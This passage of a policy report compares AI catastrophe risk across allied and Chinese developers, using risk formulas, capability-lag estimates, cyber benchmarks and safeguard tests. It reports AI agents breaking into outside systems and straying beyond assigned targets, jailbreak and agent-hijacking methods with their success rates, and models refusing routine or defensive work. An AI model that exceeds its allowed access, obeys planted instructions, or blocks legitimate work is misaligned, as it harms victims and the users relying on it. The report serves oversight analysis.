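Accidents at separate developers do not follow the minimum or the maximum. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe by accident in a given year, and suppose that the accidents are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of no catastrophe is the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. The chance of at least one is therefore:

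P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If one developer has a 1 percent chance of an accident in a given year and another has a 0.5 percent chance, the chance of at least one accident, P, is 1.495 percent. This is slightly less than the sum of 1.5 percent, which counts twice the chance that both have accidents in the same year. The weakest-link formula would give 1 percent, the riskier developer's figure, and the best-shot formula would give 0.5 percent.

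When each developer has only a small chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting any one developer's chance by 0.1 percentage points lowers the total risk by almost 0.1 points. A rule that covers only some developers is therefore useful in proportion to the risk it removes. But the weakest-link view of accidents is approximately right when one developer is extremely dangerous. If one company had a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, removing one percentage point of risk elsewhere would lower the total by only 0.1 points.

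The assumption of independence is convenient but often false. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers can justify claims that their systems are safe, considers the same formula for several AI systems at one developer and rejects it as naive. A developer that saw one system make a competent but failed attempt to copy its own weights would probably watch all its similar systems more closely, so a second attempt would be less likely to succeed.

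The same can happen between companies. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave AI companies a much stronger commercial reason to invest in safety. Warning signs lead companies to put more effort into safety, which reduces later warning signs. Nobody has this chance to react if a catastrophe comes without warning.

### A worked example of residual risk

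The accident formula can be used to test the claim that allied-only rules leave most of the risk in place. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose four allied developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe and three outside developers each have a 0.5 percent chance, perhaps because the allied systems are more capable. The allied developers contribute 4 percentage points and the outside developers 1.5, for a total of about 5.5 percent a year (5.4 percent by the exact formula). If allied rules cut the risk at each allied developer by 80 percent and don't affect the outside developers, the allied contribution falls to 0.8 points and the total falls to about 2.3 percent.

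The rules have removed 58 percent of the original risk. Developers the rules do not cover account for 1.5 of the remaining 2.3 points, or 65 percent. The first percentage is relevant to deciding whether to adopt the rules, and the second to deciding what to do next once they are in place.

Changing the inputs can reverse either conclusion. The totals in this table are simple sums.

| Inputs changed from the example | Total before | Total after | Share removed | Outside share of the remainder |
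|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 2.3% | 58% | 65% |
| Outside developers at 1% each | 7.0% | 3.8% | 46% | 79% |
| Outside developers at 0.1% each | 4.3% | 1.1% | 74% | 27% |
| Seven outside developers at 0.5% each | 7.5% | 4.3% | 43% | 81% |
| Rules cut allied risk by only 50% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 36% | 43% |
| Allied developers at 2% each | 9.5% | 3.1% | 67% | 48% |
| Allied developers at 2% each, rules cut by 50% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 42% | 27% |

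Let A be the total allied risk before the rules, O the total outside risk, and r the fraction of allied risk that the rules remove. The rules leave more than half of the original combined risk if O is greater than (2r − 1)A. If A is 4 percent a year and r is 80 percent, that threshold is 2.4 percent a year, or 0.8 percent for each of three outside developers. Outside developers account for most of the remaining risk if O is greater than (1 − r)A, which in this example is 0.8 percent a year for all three combined.

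Five outside developers, each posing a 0.5 percent risk, are enough to keep slightly more than half of the total risk in place despite the rules, and CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. If the rules remove only half of the risk from allied developers, or less, they cannot remove more than half of the total, even if outside developers pose no risk.

The example also assumes that all the risk comes from independent accidents. Suppose instead that part of it is weakest-link misuse, which allied rules don't reduce because attackers can use a model the rules don't cover, and that the rest behaves as in the example. If misuse makes up half of the risk, the rules remove 29 percent of the total instead of 58 percent. If misuse makes up more than about 14 percent, the rules leave most of the total risk in place.

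There is little data for setting the inputs, but expert opinion offers a rough check. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years from 2025 to 2030. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 percent chance each of a catastrophic outcome, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible harm on a similar scale. The example's original risk comes to about 24 percent over five years, which is not extreme by comparison.

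The independent-accident formula doesn't suit the experts' figures, because one event could count under several of the risk categories. The formula would treat them as eighteen separate risks of 10 percent and give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years.

The experts expected precautions to help less than they do in the example. In a scenario where companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the expected severity of every risk fell, but the experts still gave all 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. An 80 percent cut would leave that chance above 5 percent only if it had started above 25 percent.

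### The 2026 incidents at American developers

The example assumed that an allied developer is twice as dangerous as an outside one. Events in 2026 gave some support to the view that the leading American companies pose the larger danger. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists cases in which agents from four of them entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found its models had entered the systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked one company, and Google's Gemini hacked three. In June an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website with health statistics, though it reached no personal information.

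None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and nobody knows how many small incidents to expect for each large one. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but that count is weak evidence of how serious they were.

The incidents are a reason to raise the estimate of allied risk, which makes allied rules more valuable because there is more risk for them to remove. They are also a reason to doubt that the rules would remove 80 percent of it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published detailed safety frameworks before the incidents happened. With both changes, shown in the last row of the table, the rules leave 58 percent of the original risk, and nearly three quarters of the remainder comes from allied developers. In that case, weak rules would be the main problem and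 the missing Chinese signatures a smaller one.

Some people in China draw a similar lesson. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under the Beijing city government, wrote on September 30 in a newspaper for Communist Party officials that superintelligent AI must not be developed or deployed until people are sure they can control it. He pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's trouble controlling their agents, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

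The usual reply is that American firms test and disclose more, so the public hears about their accidents and not about other companies'. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 (3.6 percent). The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* cautions that the companies may have run tests privately and that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

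A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety when few incidents are disclosed. Suppose, again for illustration, that Chinese developers' agents had caused ten incidents like those at the American firms, and that each had a one in ten chance of becoming public. The chance that none had become public would still be 35 percent.

But the reply does not show that such incidents took place. Colville found that several Chinese companies had reported agents looking for answers outside their test environments. None had disclosed an agent breaking into another organisation's systems, and no outside tester had produced evidence of it. In the closest public case, Reuters reported in August that the model Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment, according to the American firm Frontier Security. Colville attributes the episode to an error in how the firm set up the test.

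American companies' disclosure is also less voluntary than the reply suggests. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI did, Google confirmed its incidents after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, and Australia's prime minister announced the breach of the health website about three months after it happened. California sued OpenAI in November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

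Even the published accounts leave out a lot. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, collected 59 public reports of AI agents taking harmful actions their operators had not intended. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, and only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained its root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Disclosure makes American firms easier to hold to account, and the tests can reveal dangers before release, but disclosure does not make an accident at one of these firms less harmful.

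Several of the American incidents also shared a cause. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all used the same Israeli company, Irregular, for security tests that led to incidents. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. The weak link in these cases was a supplier to the most closely watched companies in the industry.

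In the extreme case of a shared cause, where the same conditions produce every accident, the chance of at least one catastrophe equals the highest individual chance, which is the weakest-link formula. The risk in the worked example would then start at 1 percent a year instead of 5.5 percent. Allied rules would halve it to 0.5 percent, but further allied effort would not reduce it until the outside developers improved. The four American companies share a supplier, which suggests an easier improvement on the allied side, since correcting one firm's procedures can protect all of its clients. Lahav said that Irregular had solved the problem the same day.

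## How capable and how widely used are Chinese models?

In the worked example, each outside developer posed half the risk of an allied one, perhaps because its models were less capable. The usual measure of that difference is the capability lag. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to about nine.

### How to measure a capability lag

CAISI first puts all the models on one scale of ability. It borrows a technique called item response theory from school testing, where a table of right and wrong answers is enough to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is:

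p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI scores models by finding the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

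The second step converts the gap in points into a lag in months. CAISI plots each country's frontier models by release date, counting a model as frontier if it beats every earlier model from that country. It fits one straight line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago the American line was at the level the Chinese line has reached now. If the American line rises by s points a month and a Chinese model is d points below it, the lag is d/s months.

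The research group Epoch AI rates models on its own scale, on which the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a leading Chinese model of late 2025, scored 145.3, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. The gap of 8.7 points equals about seven and a half months of progress at 14 points a year, or 17 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch measured for models without the newer ability to reason at length.

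These scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives a range of 139.8 to 153.2 for Qwen3-Max, which is equivalent to almost a year of progress at the frontier. Estimates based on many models are more reliable than a comparison of two.

The table lists the main estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names the American models that GLM-5.2 matched, so the lags listed for it are the time between those models' release dates and GLM-5.2's. UK AISI's estimate comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's estimate and Epoch's most recent one.

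| Source of the estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI interprets them | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
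| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI put the gap for open models at six to ten months at the start of 2025, so by its figures the gap has narrowed. Some rows compare open models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons have produced similar results in 2026 because the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese.

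### Why the estimates differ

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by six months because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek reported results on benchmarks it chose, where the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some whose questions are not public. On CAISI's benchmarks, the model performed like the older GPT-5.

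GLM-5.2 also came closer to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public test than on a private one. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9. On PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1. The gap is smaller on GPQA partly because that test has become too easy to separate strong models. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

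Developers also train for public benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about them than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because Z.ai's ranking directly affects its share price. But many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on, so the practice inflates American scores too.

A model's ranking can change quickly even when the model does not. Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted set of benchmarks, shortly after its release in July. By mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came fourth with 55 points, three behind the leader, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times.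 In November Tom's Hardware reported its score as 47, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading on 65. By then Anthropic had released a stronger model, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores.

A small gap in test scores does not necessarily mean that Chinese models are only a short time behind. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 percent in May. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. However, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

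These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies have kept some of their strongest models from the public in 2026, so the lag behind the best model in existence may be longer. The best-supported estimate for mid-2026 is a lag of roughly four to eight months, because CAISI, Epoch and UK AISI all reached figures in or near that range by different methods. The evidence for late autumn is thinner.

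### The Kimi K3 cyber assessment

An average over mathematics, science and coding is weak evidence of whether a model can help with a serious cyberattack. UK AISI and CAISI tested this more directly in their July assessment of Kimi K3. Besides the simulated network attack, they used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to taking control of what it does. The top stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

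| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks that reached the top level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model the two institutes had tested at hacking. Its result on the network test slightly overstates its ability. TechInformed pointed out that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

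Ten attempts are too few to establish how often it would succeed. One success in ten is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, seven attempts will more likely than not produce at least one success, provided nobody notices the failures.

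The comparison may be misleading because Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings come from a wider range of tasks. A model that is poor at breaking into a browser may still be good at stealing passwords or moving through a network. The testers also stopped each network attack after 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and a determined attacker could pay for more.

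How far Kimi K3 trails American models depends heavily on which ones it is compared with. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the assessment did not name the top American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 38 percent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 at 41 percent. Kimi K3's 32 percent is only a little behind these models, which Anthropic and OpenAI already sold to the public. The two sets of results are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in one and 24 percent in the other. In both, the testers had turned off the American companies' server-based safeguards, which block much of this work for ordinary users.

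CAISI is also an American agency judging its country's rivals. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on chips for China. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results, because a long lag would suggest that the controls work and a short one would support tightening them. CAISI takes some precautions, such as running the models with the developers' recommended settings and checking that it can reproduce some of the developers' own scores. British participation in the Kimi K3 tests is a further check. Even so, outsiders cannot rerun a private benchmark, and CAISI calculated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on one cyber test from only some of the tasks.

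### Cyber tests since July

Later tests, mostly by private companies, show a smaller gap. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it claimed the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). In October, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second among all models on Artificial Analysis's cyber index, completing 57 percent of the tasks, 박 reported.

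The testing company Vals ran models on two simulated corporate networks. In one, the model could get in through a public website, and in the other, it had to break into one company to reach another. DeepSeek's model completed 73 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 81 percent for Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

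The Israeli security firm A Security published a similar result in November. It built web applications with hidden flaws and ran its attack software on them with each model in turn. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, matching or beating all five closed models in the test. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the comparison left out Anthropic. DeepSeek's model also went outside its assigned target more often than the others.

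These results are consistent with the July assessment, because finding planted flaws in a web application is easier than building a working attack on Chrome. Chinese models may be close to the leaders at common kinds of attack and still far behind at the hardest. Nobody has published ExploitBench results for the Chinese models released in the autumn, so it is unclear whether they have caught up on the hardest attacks.

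A developer can also deliberately limit a model's abilities. Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal hacking test. A similar version without this and other precautions scored 90.5 percent. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that even the weakened model did better than its predecessor, and that no outsider has verified the figures.

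### Chips and distillation

American export controls keep Chinese companies from getting the best chips for training AI. With fewer or slower chips, a company has to train smaller models or train them for less time, and it can run fewer experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored only five points lower on Epoch's index, so Chinese companies have evidently found ways to train capable models with less computing.

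Some of this is ordinary engineering. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with an earlier version of the US export controls. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted towards computing efficiency after the 2022 controls. They also counted how often developers copied language-model code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to work on it themselves. Around major American policy announcements, copying rose by 0.143 copies a week for each project linked to China and by 0.012 for each project linked to the United States. They say this is consistent with the controls encouraging open development in China, but it does not prove that the controls caused the rise.

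A more disputed explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. This takes less computing because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error that produced good answers. Companies commonly distill their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

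Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, The Decoder reported. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the export controls cover. On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers more generally of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times.

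Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reports Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3, which it released two months after GLM-5.2. The company told Yicai Global that it kept the same base model and improved it through much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the new model gained 7 points on Artificial Analysis's index and tied with Kimi K3. Z.ai also built automatic graders to check the model's work, which suggests that it put in training effort of its own. But a company that distilled a rival's answers would probably use them in post-training too, so Z.ai's account cannot rule out distillation.

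The Decoder argues that Anthropic's filters could explain Kimi K3's test results. The filters block advanced hacking questions, so a developer who trained a model on Claude's answers would get plenty of coding and general knowledge but very little about attacks. That model would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. If the argument is right, the filters also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to other developers. But GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern. CAISI found it about six months behind overall and only four months behind at cyber tasks.

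This distinction affects how the lag will change. A company that depends on copying American models will struggle when American developers make copying harder, while one that does its own post-training mainly needs chips. Both approaches became harder in the autumn. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and American companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of computing power.

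Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running a model, according to Tom's Hardware. Its estimate that the lag could grow to nine months assumes that the restrictions on distillation work. Z.ai improved an existing base model in two months, which is a reason to doubt that more expensive chips would stop progress altogether.

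### Who uses Chinese models

The most capable models are not always the most widely used. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, but that its first-month downloads from Hugging Face were only a tenth of DeepSeek-R1's and less than 5 percent of those of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

The best recent figures on use come from science. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used software to search 21 million articles for the names of language models and then judge whether the authors had used each model or only mentioned it. This produced 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The table shows the share of papers from the first half of 2026 that used each family of models.

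| Model family | Papers that used one family | Papers that used several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Researchers who use several model families in a paper are often comparing them, so the first column is better evidence of which models researchers choose to work with. In that column, Chinese models made up about 60 percent of open-weight use. Qwen accounted for most of that, while Kimi hardly appeared despite its high scores. Papers are published months after researchers choose their models, so the newest models are undercounted.

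Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for research field and date, Dunivin estimated that a paper from a Chinese institution had a 37.1 percent chance of relying on a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent for a paper with no visible link to China. In 2023 the figures were 2.2 and 0.3 percent. The comparison has a serious gap because the data included an author's country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen.

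Jin and colleagues seemingly reached the opposite conclusion, that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates. The findings probably differ because researchers can discuss a model or include it in a comparison without relying on it. Jin and colleagues also found that American patents hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies use such models in published work. Companies may prefer not to name a Chinese model in a legal document, so patents probably understate commercial use.

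Users also improve the models. In 2024, Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family, which outside developers can modify. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests in every size class they examined, with the largest gains among small models. Tests at release can therefore underestimate what an open-weight model will eventually be able to do.

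An attacker needs only one copy of a model, so capability matters more than the number of users for deliberate misuse. Popularity matters more for accidents and for how many users a hidden flaw would affect. It also makes a model harder to restrict, because more businesses would have to replace it. The Chinese lead in open models is not secure. Alibaba has released its larger Qwen 4 only as a closed model, and a small American open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, has tied with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Tom's Hardware.

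Some allied countries already build national models on Chinese ones. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. People who inspected its configuration files found that it was based on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese company Abeja built another government-funded model on Qwen, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also based on Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Both countries belong to the international testing network, which does not include China. A rule based on developers' nationality would have to specify whether Rakuten's model counts as Japanese or Chinese.

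## How do their safeguards compare with those of allied developers?

Capability tests measure the most a model can do, and safeguards determine how much of that a hostile user can get from it. People who call Chinese safeguards weak can mean that the models comply with openly harmful requests, that they refuse such requests but comply when a user manipulates the prompt, or that the companies do not test for dangerous abilities or do not publish the results. The same model can be strong by one of these measures and weak by another. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request the researchers put to it directly, but hardly any once they had manipulated the prompt.

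### Refusing harmful requests

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with tasks such as planning a cyberattack, building malicious software and evading security defences. Many hacking tasks are also ordinary security work, so each request clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them.

GLM-5.2 behaved differently when CAISI gave it tasks without an openly malicious purpose. On ten of ExploitBench's Chrome attack tasks, CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 6 percent chance of refusing none of the ten.

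Other government tests of Chinese models found similarly weak safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program operates without its source code, but not consistently enough to hinder the tests.

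GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models did, but much more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer would count against a model as much as a useful one.

GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, refusing none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which had both legitimate and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 also refused no hacking tasks in CAISI's evaluation. The biology results differed, possibly because SaferAI's tasks seemed more innocent than CAISI's questions. SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months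 behind leading American models at both kinds of task, so the model is capable enough for the missing refusals to matter.

To compare safeguards, CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers face, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers without adding filters, because a hostile user could do the same. It did not test the online services of Z.ai or DeepSeek, which may block more. The results are a fair guide to what an attacker could get from each model, but they do not isolate how well each company trained its model to refuse.

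Filters may explain much of the American advantage in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and agent software on biological research tasks. Refusals most often came from the provider's filters, before the model began to reason about the task.

However, a system can have a high refusal rate without distinguishing dangerous work from safe work. The combinations that Wintermute and colleagues tested refused 1 to 62 percent of tasks with a concealed hazard and 7 to 74 percent of routine tasks. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. If a system refuses 60 percent of both, scientists have a good reason to use something else.

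Safeguards can also block legitimate security work. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). SaferAI would count GLM-5.2's compliance with such requests as a failed safeguard, but it helped the victim of a real attack.

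The newest Chinese models may refuse direct, openly harmful requests nearly as often as allied models do. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that the unmodified model refused such requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, so it had little reason to overstate the model's safeguards.

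### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A user who wants dangerous help will probably keep trying after the first refusal, so CAISI repeated its cyber requests with 30 publicly available jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests. CAISI measured detail as well as compliance because the jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, and so less useful. In biology, GLM-5.2 also resisted the public jailbreaks moderately well, but it complied more often than the American models.

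CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads to make the agent work for the outsider instead of its user. Hijacking harms the user, so it is a greater concern for widely used models. CAISI built a simulated office and combined three routes of attack (emails, calendar events and documents) with four malicious tasks. For each combination, it chose the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of cases, then tested it on a separate set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

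Public attacks are an easy test because a developer can train its model to resist them. CAISI next used an automated system to search for new attacks suited to each model, running the search five times on a single task and route. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did far worse against jailbreaks. Struppek and his colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety-testing non-profit in California, tried three kinds of jailbreak on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Each succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in every area. An attacker could prepare them in between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, without great expertise. One was a prompt that people had already shared on social media for DeepSeek's previous model. It worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had either ignored a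 known weakness or failed to fix it. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues ran all of their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, so open weights do not excuse this result. The company could have added filters to the service and corrected the weakness for everyone using it.

DeepSeek's reputation for weak safeguards goes back further. CAISI published an evaluation of its models in September 2025. Later that year, China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek's own technical papers reported a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said a "risk control system" dealt with the problem, but the project's researchers still obtained instructions for making weapons and drugs from DeepSeek's website in about five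 minutes. They got similar instructions from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When they tried one of the same prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed their accounts.

Despite GLM-5.2's better showing, Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3, did poorly in Anthropic's tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while none of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with their usual safeguards. The comparison is partly uneven, because one of Anthropic's methods involved altering the downloaded weights, which outsiders cannot do to Claude. But a method that only used a deceptive prompt still worked 64 percent of the time against GLM-5.3, according to Tom's Hardware.

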